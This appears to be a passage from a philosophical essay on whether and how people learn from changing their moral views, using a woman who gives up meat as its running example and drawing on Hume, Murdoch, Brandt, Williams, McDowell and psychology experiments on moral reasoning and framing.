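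If Ruth also had a credence of 0.9 in the permission, she gave only 0.1 to the claim that buying meat is wrong, when her other beliefs committed her to at least 0.8. She could easily have missed this inconsistency. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) suggest in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* that people often miss inconsistencies among their moral beliefs because they bring only a few of them to mind at once. Ruth might think of the principle when she sees someone kick a dog and rely on the permission at the butcher's. She also had a motive not to compare them. Kumar and May write in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that studies suggest people who want to go on eating meat find reasons to believe that animals on factory farms don't suffer. Ruth didn't do that, but she may have avoided the subject.

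The guarantee of 0.8 depends on having few premises and being confident of them. If Ruth had credences of only 0.7 in the principle and the factual belief, her credence in the conclusion would only have to be at least 0.4, and she could consistently think that buying meat is probably fine. With five premises, each at 0.9, the minimum is 0.5. A person may therefore accept every step of a long moral argument and still reasonably doubt its conclusion.

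If this is why Ruth stops believing that buying meat is permissible, she has derived her new view from other beliefs and can give her reasons for it. Whether she has learned that buying meat is wrong depends on whether her premises are true and her reasoning is valid. Someone who believes that foreigners don't matter can validly conclude that he may cheat them, which makes his views more consistent but also more mistaken.

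### Which belief to give up

Ruth could also have restored consistency by keeping the permission. At most two of the three claims can be true, so consistent credences in them can add up to 2 at most. Ruth's add up to 2.7, and she has to take at least 0.7 off somewhere. She could do so in any of these ways:

| | Principle | Factual belief | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
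| Ruth gives up the permission | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ruth gives up the principle | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ruth becomes less sure of everything | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Each of the last three rows is consistent. Ruth could be so sure that there is nothing wrong with eating bacon that she gives up the principle and decides that causing severe suffering for a small pleasure must sometimes be all right. She would have noticed the same inconsistency as if she had stopped eating meat. The inconsistency therefore explains why Ruth had to change something, but not why she changed her mind about meat.

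How sure a person feels can depend on habit, so the belief Ruth was least sure of was not necessarily the one she should give up. After twenty years of Sunday roasts, she may well have been surest that eating meat was permissible.

The best-known method for resolving such conflicts is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and adjusts either until they fit. According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, the most she can aim for is coherence between her theory and her intuitions. Rawls rejected utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, because its practical consequences conflicted with his intuitions.

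In the wide version of the method, the person also considers her other beliefs, including those about what tends to distort judgement. This gives Ruth a reason to trust the principle more than the permission, and she can find it by thinking about things she already knew. Her old stake in eating meat counts against the permission, while she had no similar stake in the principle, which could only disadvantage her. This reason persuades her only because she also believes that such a stake distorts her own judgement. People who start from different beliefs may reach different equilibria, and a consistent bigot may reach one too.

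Philosophers also disagree about what to do when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case. Generalists usually favour the principle, and particularists the judgement. Lerner (2013) argues against generalism, using evidence that people readily accept false universal statements such as "All ducks lay eggs" (drakes don't). Ruth may similarly have agreed that causing severe suffering for a small pleasure is always wrong when she only thought it was usually wrong. A particularist need not favour the permission, even though it is a judgement about a particular practice, because Ruth also judges that it would be wrong to keep a dog in a crate all its life for the sake of a snack. She can compare the dog with the pig without stating any principle.

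### Comparing cases without a principle

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this sort of comparison moral consistency reasoning. Paulo (2019) retells their main example in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. During the Second World War, a Norwegian family took in Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter who had collapsed at their door, snow-blind and near death. The mother admired him, but the Nazis would murder the family if they found him there, so she reluctantly decided to hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could find no morally relevant difference between him and Jan. The family decided to save Jan.

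Jan and Marius are different people, so it isn't a formal contradiction to think that one family should surrender Jan and another should protect Marius. Campbell and Kumar call the mother's responses practically inconsistent, meaning they would have led to incompatible actions if the two cases had been the same case. Emotions and motives, as well as beliefs, can be inconsistent in this way, so the account applies to Ruth even if her view of meat was more a feeling than a belief.

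Paulo divides the process into five steps, which in Ruth's case might go like this:

1. She has quick, intuitive responses. A dog in a crate horrifies her, and a pig in a crate leaves her cold.
2. She notices on reflection that the cases are alike and her responses are not, and she looks for a difference that would justify this. Perhaps dogs are more intelligent.
3. The difference fails to convince her, because pigs are intelligent too. She now feels the inconsistency and wants to be rid of it.
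4. She either revises the response that seems less tenable or proposes another difference, such as the fact that people keep dogs as companions.
5. If she has proposed another difference, she tests it on a new case, such as a stray dog that nobody wants, and starts again.

Peter Singer used the last step to defend his argument that people who would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond should also help starving children abroad. He anticipated the objection that many other people could help those children, so he added idle bystanders to the pond example and asked whether their presence would make it all right to let the child drown.

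The account describes well how a friend might lead Ruth from dogs to pigs, and Kumar and May think many people become vegetarians this way. But it doesn't explain what makes one response less tenable than another. Jan's hostess could have said that the family in Oslo would have to give Marius up, even though she loved him. She rejected that idea because it revolted her, and a person who felt less for Marius might have reasoned just as consistently and given up both men. Ruth could likewise have ended up caring less about dogs.

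Experiments with trolley cases suggest that the order in which people consider the cases can affect their judgments. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. But participants who first judge that pushing him is wrong are more likely to say that diverting the trolley is wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that even professional philosophers are prone to order effects, and treats these effects as lapses of clear thinking. Kumar and May defend the participants, who they think are probably trying to treat like cases alike.

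They may be right, but a participant learns nothing about trolleys from the order of the questions. Suppose she would have kept approving of diverting the trolley if that question had come first. Then her consistency did not determine which judgement she kept. Ruth may have started by thinking about her own dog, and she might have reached another view if she had started with her grandmother's ham.

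### Experiments on moral argument

Some psychologists doubt that reasoning of this kind changes many views. Jonathan Haidt, quoted in Stanley (2019), wrote that moral reasoning is usually "a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached". On his view, Ruth may have turned against meat for some other reason and worked out the argument about dogs and pigs afterwards. Kumar and May reply that people can reason without being aware of it, and that reasons someone thinks of only afterwards can still influence her later judgements. Ruth's own account can't settle the question, but researchers can get better evidence by randomly assigning people to consider an argument or not.

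#### Counterexamples

Horne and colleagues used the Transplant dilemma, in which a doctor could save five dying patients by killing one person for his organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong. But most people also agree strongly that in life-or-death situations one should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. The experimenters tested whether people would agree less with that principle after considering the dilemma.

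In their first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged a series of short stories. The last story was the Transplant dilemma for some and a story with no moral content for the rest. They then rated their agreement with the principle on an unmarked slider, scored from 0 to 100. About six hours later, 67 of them rated it again. Among these 67, people who had read the dilemma agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay, which are medium to large effects by the usual conventions.

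The second experiment began with 373 people and ended with 117. In a random pair of one person who had read the dilemma and one who had not, the one who had not rated the principle higher about 82 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent after the delay, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The figure was 67 per cent among participants who rated the principle only after the delay and so had no earlier answer to repeat.

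The patients were imaginary, so the participants received no new facts about the world. Thinking about the case still seems to have made many of them less sure of a general principle. Ruth, by contrast, kept her principle and gave up a judgement about a particular practice. The experiment therefore supports the claims that people revise moral beliefs to make them fit together and that the principle may be what they give up.

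The experiments have limitations. About two-thirds of the participants in each one didn't return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of participants who did. Nobody rated the principle before reading the dilemma, so the evidence of revision comes from comparing groups. Horne and colleagues also admit that some participants may not have realised at first that "whatever means necessary" included killing an innocent person. If so, those participants found out what they had agreed to, and may never have believed the stronger principle.

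#### The veil of ignorance

Rawls proposed that people could find fair principles by imagining choosing them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the idea in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Those in the veil condition first said what they would want a decision-maker to do if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, and then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma.

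In the footbridge case, for example, someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a 5/6 chance of dying if nobody pushes the man and a 1/6 chance if somebody does. Behind the veil, self-interest therefore favours pushing him. Huang and colleagues found that people who had done the exercise later made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real decision between a more and a less effective charity. They concluded that the effect came from impartial thinking rather than from anchoring on an earlier answer, reasoning about probabilities or simply taking another person's perspective.

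A follow-up study concerned who should get a ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and another 1,276 in a replication, which policy they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were young or old. Older participants ordinarily opposed giving priority to younger patients, but favoured it after the exercise.

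The veil exercise asks people to set aside a fact they know, namely who they are, and gives them no new ones. The ventilator result is relevant to Ruth because it shows that people can correct for a personal stake by thinking about it. But whether they learned what is right depends on whether this kind of impartiality is a good guide, and Rawls, who devised the veil, was not a utilitarian. To apply the exercise to meat, Ruth would also have to imagine that she might turn out to be a pig, which someone who thinks that pigs don't matter morally would refuse to do.

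#### Reasons for the other side

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) found much more resistance. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and then chose again. People who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than people who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Whatever they read, most people kept their original choice, and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. They also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably.

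Stanley and colleagues attribute the resistance partly to biased, motivated evaluation, but some of it may be reasonable. A person who chose an option because she found the reasons for it stronger will rate those reasons higher afterwards, and if she has already thought of the opposing reasons, reading them again shouldn't change her mind. The reasons in the experiment were considerations for or against a choice in a dilemma that participants had already read. To the extent that these reasons added no facts, the experiment tested the kind of change that Ruth underwent, and it suggests that such changes are uncommon, at least within a single session.

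The result is compatible with that of Horne and colleagues, who measured how strongly people agreed with a principle. If Ruth's credence in the permission had fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, she would have reported much weaker agreement on a slider but kept buying bacon. Horne and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people reject or distort evidence that others present but find it harder to dismiss a conflict among their own beliefs. This is a conjecture, because they did not compare the two kinds of conflict directly.

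Reasoning does not always push people in a utilitarian direction. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports that people became more sensitive to moral norms when Ng, Luke and Gawronski had them think about the reasons for their choices. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear what sort of reasoning had this effect.

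#### Classes on the ethics of meat

In the experiment closest to Ruth's case in subject matter, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned university students in an ethics class to study an argument for vegetarianism or one for charitable giving, then tracked what they bought to eat on campus. The results were published in 2020. According to Kumar and May, the students who had studied vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks. The three researchers published a replication in 2023. Kumar and May think it remarkable that studying an argument had any effect on what students ate. The measure is demanding because it records purchases rather than opinions.

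But the students probably learned new facts along with the argument. They read an argument that eating meat from factory farms violates the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. To apply that principle, a student needs to know what happens on factory farms, and some may not have known. The class may have changed those students' views by teaching them new facts, as the findings about animal suffering did for the Ruth who doubted that animals suffer. Others may have already known the relevant facts and, like the original Ruth, only now put them together. Researchers could separate the two groups by asking students beforehand what they knew about factory farms, then checking whether the well-informed ones changed their views as much as the rest.

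Professional ethicists know the arguments about eating meat better than almost anyone. Sneddon (2020) summarises a survey by Schönegger and Wagner that compared ethicists with other philosophers and with academics outside philosophy. The groups' behaviour differed consistently only on vegetarianism. This may mean that the arguments persuade people who have had years to consider them, or that people who already care about animals are more likely to become ethicists.

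Changes in moral judgement outside such interventions are harder to trace to reasoning. Rehren (2020) measured how stable people's moral judgements were over time, using sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley cases and two standard moral questionnaires. The changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in response to reasons. Ruth may have reasoned her way from dogs to pigs, but her being able to state the argument now is weak evidence that it changed her mind.

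## Seeing the same facts differently

A person can also change her view of someone without inferring anything from what she already believed. The philosopher Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example in her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, in her 1970 book *The Sovereignty of Good*.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* quotes a passage about a mother, M, who feels that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but noisy, childish, and "certainly unpolished and lacking in dignity". But M is a very correct person, so she treats D perfectly and never lets her opinion show.

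In time M begins to doubt her judgment of D. She admits that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died in the meantime, so M gets no new evidence about D and has no chance to behave differently towards her.

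Murdoch set up the example this way to oppose philosophers who located morality in choices and outward actions. M's actions were faultless all along, so if she has improved, it must be in how she thinks of D. Murdoch called this inner activity "attention", and she believed that through just and loving attention we can discover what someone is really like. According to *Iris Murdoch*, a study of her political and moral thought, she identified goodness with an ability to see people undistorted by one's fears, expectations or wishes about them. On this view, M's jealousy had kept her from seeing what D was really like, and she learned something when she got past it.

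A sceptic can describe the same events without saying that M discovered anything. On this account, D laughed loudly, dressed as she pleased and didn't stand on ceremony. M used to dislike this and now likes it, so she has replaced a disapproving word with an approving one. M may even be deceiving herself, since it is unpleasant to despise her son's wife, especially if D is dead. Murdoch anticipated this objection and answered that she had in mind a case in which love or justice moved M. She therefore stipulated that M's change was a good one. The example makes it plausible that such a change could be learning, but it doesn't show how M could check that hers was.

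The word "vulgar" is hard to divide into a neutral description and a negative verdict, though the sceptic assumes it can be. A loud laugh at a funeral might be vulgar while a loud sneeze would not be, and someone with no sense of what people find objectionable about vulgarity would struggle to predict what else the word applies to. If the two parts can't be separated, M may have learned something about D that nobody could state without evaluative words. She would have learned no factual information, but she would have done more than start liking what she used to dislike.

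Ruth's change is a little different. She now describes the crate as a place where an animal cannot turn round. A farmer could accept that description, and Ruth has known for years that it is true, but the fact has only now begun to affect her. Decision theorists have a formal model of how a known feature can begin to count in this way, but we can't use it to judge whether Ruth was right to let it count.

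### Brandt's test for desires

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to criticise desires without using any moral words. He proposed a procedure that he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, sets out and then attacks. Despite its name, it needs no therapist. Applied to Ruth, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Ruth picks something that she wants for its own sake, such as the taste of bacon, and ignores any further benefits it might bring.
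2. She collects the relevant information that is available to her. Brandt doesn't require her to know everything.
3. She represents this information to herself repeatedly, as vividly as she can and at an appropriate time, which for Ruth might be when she is standing at the meat counter.
4. She sees whether she still wants bacon.

Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise. He excluded from it anything that might bring values in with the facts, including an adviser's prestige, rewards, punishments, artificial relaxation and evaluative language. M's actual thinking about D does not fit the procedure, because it relied heavily on evaluative words such as "snobbish" and "vulgar".

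Brandt also explained why picturing a known fact could change a desire. In *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998), he relied on the psychology of conditioning, which holds that people come to want a kind of event more if it has accompanied pleasant events. A desire formed this way may reflect an unrepresentative past. Brandt listed seven such defects, including generalising from abnormal cases, accepting a teacher's suggestions, and overlooking unpleasant facts about the thing desired. Ruth learned to like bacon at family breakfasts, where she experienced the smell and the company but never saw the crate. When she pictures the crate while looking at the bacon, she begins to connect two things she had always known about but never experienced together.

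This explanation goes beyond the claim that Ruth came to feel differently, and she could find out that it is wrong. If it is right, her liking for bacon should fade over many repetitions, and faster when she thinks about crates with the bacon in front of her than when she thinks about them in the bath.

The procedure has odd results as a standard for judging desires, though. Brandt conceded that some desires people learned very firmly in childhood might resist any amount of reflection, and he counted them as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who knows exactly how drink has harmed him, but still craves it, would then have a rational craving. If Ruth's love of bacon were equally hard to change, it would pass the test even though her neighbour's milder liking failed it on the same facts. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that the procedure neither weakens nor strengthens.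 This would avoid calling the alcoholic's craving rational, but the test would still partly measure how hard a desire is to change.

The opposite worry is that enough repetition could put people off sensible desires. Brandt replied that he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, answers that this does not help him, because what "would actually" happen in a procedure that nobody has carried out is still hypothetical. Ruth could carry it out, but if her desire disappeared, she would know only that repetition had removed it. She would still need a reason to think that the desire had been a mistake or that she was better off without it.

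### How vividness can mislead

Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, objected that vividness can distort a person's judgement as well as inform it. A patient who needs an operation to save her sight might understand what the surgeon will do and want the operation. If she pictures every incision the night before, she may stop wanting it, although she has found no reason against it. Ruth might likewise lose her taste for mushrooms if she pictures in detail the manure they grow in. If a desire disappears when someone pictures the facts vividly, that is therefore only weak evidence that something was wrong with the desire.

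Peter Railton's theory of a person's good can handle the patient's case. As Loeb (1995) quotes him, Railton holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The patient who has pictured the incisions may feel too sick to want the operation but still want her ordinary self to go through with it. This helps only if the pictures haven't also distorted her view of what her ordinary self should want. Philosophers still disagree about the theory, and Zhuang (2025) argues against it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. The theory also covers only what is good for the person herself. A fully informed Ruth might advise ordinary Ruth to keep eating bacon because she enjoys it, but that would not settle whether she wrongs the pig.

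David Velleman objects that the same facts can be made vivid in different ways, with different effects. Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid", which Velleman (1988) examines, does not specify which way is meant. Ruth could picture a single sow biting the bars of her crate, or a whole shed seen from above. She could also picture the piglets a sow may crush when she can lie down where she likes, a reason farmers give for using crates. All these pictures might be accurate, and Ruth might already know everything in them, yet the first could put her off bacon and the last could reconcile her to it.

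Some evidence suggests that a story's medium affects how readers reason about ethics. According to a summary by NewsLab, McEntee, Coleman and Yaschur gave people stories about elder abuse, drug abuse and homelessness, in vivid or plainer prose and with or without photographs. The photographs advanced readers' ethical reasoning, while the vivid prose made readers more compassionate but didn't advance their reasoning. But a photograph also contains information that a story may leave out, such as how old and frail someone looks, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of vividness from the effect of new facts.

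Numbers raise the same difficulty. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes how people who would go to great lengths to rescue one victim often become numb when that victim is one of many. Ruth might be moved by one sow and unmoved by a million, even though the million includes the one. At least one of these responses must be misleading her. Slovic regards the numbness as the failure, and if he is right, picturing a single animal corrects an error. But Ruth can agree with him only if she already believes that a million suffering animals matter at least as much as one, and she doesn't get that belief from how vivid either picture is.

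### Imagination and conversion

Brandt used vivid representation to test desires, while Bernard Williams thought that imagination was part of deliberation itself. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), Williams argued that what a person has reason to do depends on the motives she already has, or on those she could reach from them by sound deliberation. A desire based on a false belief doesn't give her a reason to act, so someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol.

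Williams counted loyalties, personal projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, along with desires. He also thought deliberation could change them. A person may want something until she imagines concretely what it would be like, and then lose the desire. Imagination can also "create new possibilities and new desires". So if Ruth spends an evening imagining life in a crate and no longer wants bacon, Williams can say she has deliberated well, even if she could not write her thoughts down as premises and a conclusion. If she cared about animals all along, then for years she may have had a reason to give up meat without knowing it.

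He did not say exactly where deliberation stops. In his view there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and a good theory should preserve this vagueness. That seems true to life, but it means we often cannot use his theory to determine whether someone like Ruth reasoned her way to a new desire or merely acquired one.

Williams did deny that a person can have a reason that has no connection with her motives. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. Williams called the family's claim an external reason statement, and argued against such statements roughly as follows:

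- A reason must be able to explain why someone acts. The supposed reason cannot explain anything Owen does unless he comes to believe in it, and if he believes in it, he will have a new motive.
- He might get the belief and the motive from his family's stirring speeches. But that isn't enough for someone who defends external reasons, who needs Owen to get them because he is considering the matter correctly.
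- Williams thought this would have to mean that Owen deliberated correctly. But by assumption, Owen has no motive from which deliberation could lead him there. If he had one, his reason would have been internal after all.

Williams concluded that external reason statements are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, for example that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

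John McDowell rejects the last step of the argument. In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), he agrees that Owen would have to come to see the matter correctly, but denies that Owen would have to get there by reasoning. People with a good upbringing see some considerations as reasons without being argued into it. Someone who lacked that upbringing might need something more like a conversion, that he couldn't have reached by reasoning from his earlier motives. The change could still count as an improvement in his grasp of the matter because of what he can now see.

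The disagreement matters most if Ruth had never cared about pigs. Suppose a film about one farm moves her so much that she begins to care. If she could not have come to care by deliberating from her earlier motives, Williams would say that she had no reason to give up meat until the film changed her. McDowell can say that she had a reason all along and that the film enabled her to recognise it. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* surveys several later arguments for Williams's side and finds none sufficient.

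But McDowell's view needs some way to tell a conversion that improves a person's vision from one that damages it. Owen might enlist after a conversion and feel certain that he now understands family honour. His certainty doesn't show that he does, because someone who joins a fanatical sect may be just as certain. We also can't hold it against him that he didn't reason his way there, since McDowell allows that good conversions can happen without reasoning. To judge Owen's conversion, we would have to know independently whether family honour is a reason to join the army.

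Calling a change a conversion can assume that it was an improvement. Liberti's *On Radical Moral Change* discusses Kristján Kristjánsson's account of "epiphanic" moral conversions, which are abrupt, emotional and usually unplanned, and which he defines as changes for the better. On this account, nobody could call Ruth's change after the film a moral conversion without first deciding that it was an improvement. M's change wouldn't qualify even if it was an improvement, because she worked at it slowly and on purpose.

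### The disease problem

Describing the same options differently can also change people's choices without giving them any new information. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent preferred the certain programme.

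A second group faced the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme this time, and 78 per cent chose the gamble. But if 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the programmes hadn't changed.

No individual changed her mind in this comparison, because each group saw only one version. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, we can work out how many people the wording must have influenced. At most 22 per cent would have chosen the certain programme in both versions, while 72 per cent chose it in the first. That leaves at least

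72 − 22 = 50 per cent

who would have chosen the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Some participants may have understood the two versions differently. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people can read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the certain programme really would sound better in the first version. Participants who read it this way were responding to different supposed facts. But those who took the numbers as exact and still chose differently had learned nothing about the disease or the programmes. M also replaced one description with another and reversed her preference, so we need some reason to think she did better than they did.

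### What could separate M from the participants

M's case may differ in that her new view remains stable even though she knows both descriptions. She thought of D as vulgar for years, remembers doing so, and still prefers the new description. The participants' choices are less stable. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky reported that people often gave conflicting answers even when they saw both versions within a few minutes. They were puzzled when someone pointed out the conflict. Even after rereading the problems, they were still drawn to the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other, though they also wanted to be consistent.

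Ruth could try something similar by checking whether her view survives a change of words, from "pig" to "pork" or from "crate" to "farrowing unit". If it changed with the words, she would have good reason to distrust it. But a stable view need not be correct. A lifelong snob has a stable view of vulgarity, and a participant could make her answers stable by deciding always to count deaths, without having learned that this is the better way to choose. A good insight can also be unstable. A man may see how badly he treats his brother only while sitting beside him in hospital, and forget it by the weekend.

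Another possible difference is that M's new description fits the details better. "200 are saved" and "400 die" fit every detail of the disease problem equally well, so further thought about the programmes could not favour one over the other. But M might remember that D was as unceremonious with a bishop as with the postman, and that D was mortified when she found she had hurt someone's feelings, which would support "simple". If instead D used to mimic the neighbours' accents behind their backs, "vulgar" might be the better word. M has to be careful, since someone looking for the good in another person will probably remember more of it.

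Relying on details has a deeper problem. If M's memories show that D never meant to offend anyone, M has learned a fact about D's intentions, but by ordinary inference from what she remembered, much as Ruth may have reasoned from dogs to pigs. Suppose instead that M's view of D's intentions, and of everything else she could state without evaluative words, never changed. Then no remembered fact by itself favours the new description. The new description can fit D better only if M can recognise something good in how D behaved. Murdoch thought that people have this ability, and some philosophers think they exercise it through their emotions. The sceptic thinks that M has only started to like D. Murdoch and the sceptic disagree about whether the details include anything good for M to recognise, so appealing to the details cannot settle their disagreement.

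M also knows that she was jealous, and jealousy would have made her think badly of D whatever D was like. So she has a reason to distrust her old view, and that reason doesn't depend on her new one. A participant who learns about framing has no similar reason to prefer one of her views over the other, because she knows that the wording affects people but not which wording has misled her.

But discovering a bias against D doesn't show M that D is delightful. If jealousy was M's only basis for thinking D vulgar, M should perhaps have given up that opinion and formed no other. She also doesn't know how strong her bias was, so she may overcorrect, like someone who knows her watch is slow but not by how much. And she may have acquired a new bias, because she would like to get on with her son and to think of herself as fair. By Murdoch's own standard, a wish can distort someone's view as much as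 a fear can, so M should distrust a flattering picture of D as readily as an unflattering one.

One way to tell whether M has learned something about D is to ask what she would have concluded if D had been a different sort of person. If looking again would have made M fond of any daughter-in-law, even a spiteful one, she has learned nothing about D by becoming fond of her. If M would have noticed the spite, her new view depends on what D is like. Many of the participants, by contrast, would have chosen differently if the same programmes had been worded differently. Ruth can test her revulsion by picturing a sow on straw with room to turn round, and then the mushrooms in their manure, as carefully as she pictured the crate. If all three repel her equally, she can learn very little about crates from her revulsion.

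## Whether new feelings teach anything

Ruth may have begun to feel pity or revulsion where she used to feel nothing. Whether this taught her anything depends partly on the role of feelings in moral judgement. The classic argument that moral judgement always ends in a feeling comes from David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751).

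### Hume's geometer

A geometer knows some relations between the parts of a triangle and works out others. If he knows that two of the angles are 50 and 60 degrees, he can infer that the third is 70. Hume thinks that someone who judges a killing is in a different position. Until she knows whether the dead man was the aggressor, she has to suspend judgement. Once she knows every circumstance she can condemn the killer or acquit him, but by then there is "No new fact to be ascertained". The argument has four steps:

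1. Reason discovers facts and relations, often by inferring unknown ones from known ones.
2. A person has to know all the relevant facts and relations before she can pass moral judgement.
3. When she passes judgement, therefore, reason has nothing left to discover.
4. Her judgement still adds something, so what it adds must be a feeling of approval or blame.

Hume illustrates the conclusion with two killers. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, so he made a mistake of fact. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he had her killed. People who detest Nero feel something that he had become too hardened to feel, but they haven't noticed any relation that he overlooked. When Ruth ate meat, she was more like Nero than Oedipus in this respect, because she already knew about the crates.

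Hume doesn't treat Nero's feelings as equal to everyone else's, however. He blames flattery and a long career of crime for Nero's hardness, and he credits the rest of us with a "rectitude" of disposition. So if habit had dulled Ruth's response to the crates, her new feeling could be an improvement without being a discovery. But Hume gives no test in the appendix for telling a sound disposition from a hardened or oversensitive one, so a butcher could say that Ruth's disposition used to be sound and has become oversensitive.

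### What might be left to discover

The third step depends on which relations a judge has to know beforehand. If they include moral relations, such as one act's being worse than another, the second step is false, because a judge would need to know the verdict before reaching it. If they include only non-moral relations, the third step doesn't follow, because the judge might still discover a moral relation by reasoning, as the geometer discovered the third angle. The argument succeeds only if there are no moral relations, and Hume's opponents think there are.

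Hume anticipated this reply and challenged his opponents to name the relation. In a case of ingratitude, one person does good to another and gets ill will in return, so the relation is contrariety. But if someone harms me and I do him good in return, the relation is also contrariety, and my conduct is admirable. Similarly, Hume argued that a young tree that overtops and kills its parent stands in the same relations to it as Nero did to his mother, Agrippina, yet nobody blames the tree.

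These examples show that contrariety is not the relation Hume's opponents need, but they don't rule out every other relation. The tree is also a poor match for Nero, who knew whom he was killing and meant to do it. Hume could ask why knowledge and intention should make a killing a crime. If his opponents answer that such a killing breaks the rule of right, he could reply with good reason that their argument is circular, because they find out what the rule is by examining moral relations.

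But Hume's opponents can also refuse to define moral relations in other terms. Hume points out that he can explain what it means for two and three to equal half of ten, by matching the units one by one, and he wants an equally clear account of morality. Yet people understand many things they can't define this way, such as one event coming before another. His challenge is therefore hard for anyone who thinks we can use reason to construct moral relations from non-moral ones, and easier for someone who thinks moral relations are an additional kind of relation. The second sort of opponent still has to explain how anyone detects them.

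Hume's argument applies to Ruth only if she had already made all the comparisons and drawn all the inferences. The similarity between a pig in a crate and a dog in a crate is a relation, so if she had never compared them, she did not know every relation when she ate her bacon.

Even on Hume's own theory, Ruth has a fact to discover. Hume defines virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and vice as the opposite, and he calls it "a plain matter of fact" which actions have these effects. So when Ruth thinks about the crates and feels horrified, she may learn something about how people like her respond to them. But this would show that the crates are wrong only if Hume's definition is right.

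### Three roles for a feeling

A new feeling could play three roles in Ruth's change of view. It could be evidence, if her revulsion gives her a reason to think that eating meat is wrong. It could be a mere cause, if her revulsion leads her to condemn eating meat but has no bearing on whether she should. Or it could be the change itself, if condemning eating meat is just feeling this way about it. In Hume's theory, feeling plays the third role, because he thinks nothing remains for the judge to do but feel.

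If the feeling is the change itself, "Ruth turned against meat because she came to feel differently" only restates that she turned against it. If the feeling is evidence or merely a cause, the sentence connects two separate things and could be false, since she might have condemned meat first and started to feel sick at the sight of it a month later. There is some evidence that moral judgements produce feelings in this way. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe an experiment in which people completed the fragment REVOL_ING. Those who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to write "revolting" than "revolving".

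A moral view includes concern as well as judgement, so Ruth's pity may be both part of her new view and the cause of the rest of it. Even if "she came to feel differently" only restates the change, we can still ask why her feelings changed. An answer such as "she had spent a fortnight nursing a sick dog" is not a restatement on any of these accounts.

### Feelings as perceptions of value

The philosophers Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring argue that emotions are perceptions of value, or very like them. A walker who fears a dog experiences it as dangerous, much as she sees it as brown. She doesn't choose either experience or infer it from anything else. Both kinds of experience can persist when she knows better. Two equal lines may still look unequal after she has measured them, and the dog may still frighten her after she learns it has no teeth. People can ordinarily trust what they see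 unless they have a reason not to, and on this view the walker can trust her fear in the same way.

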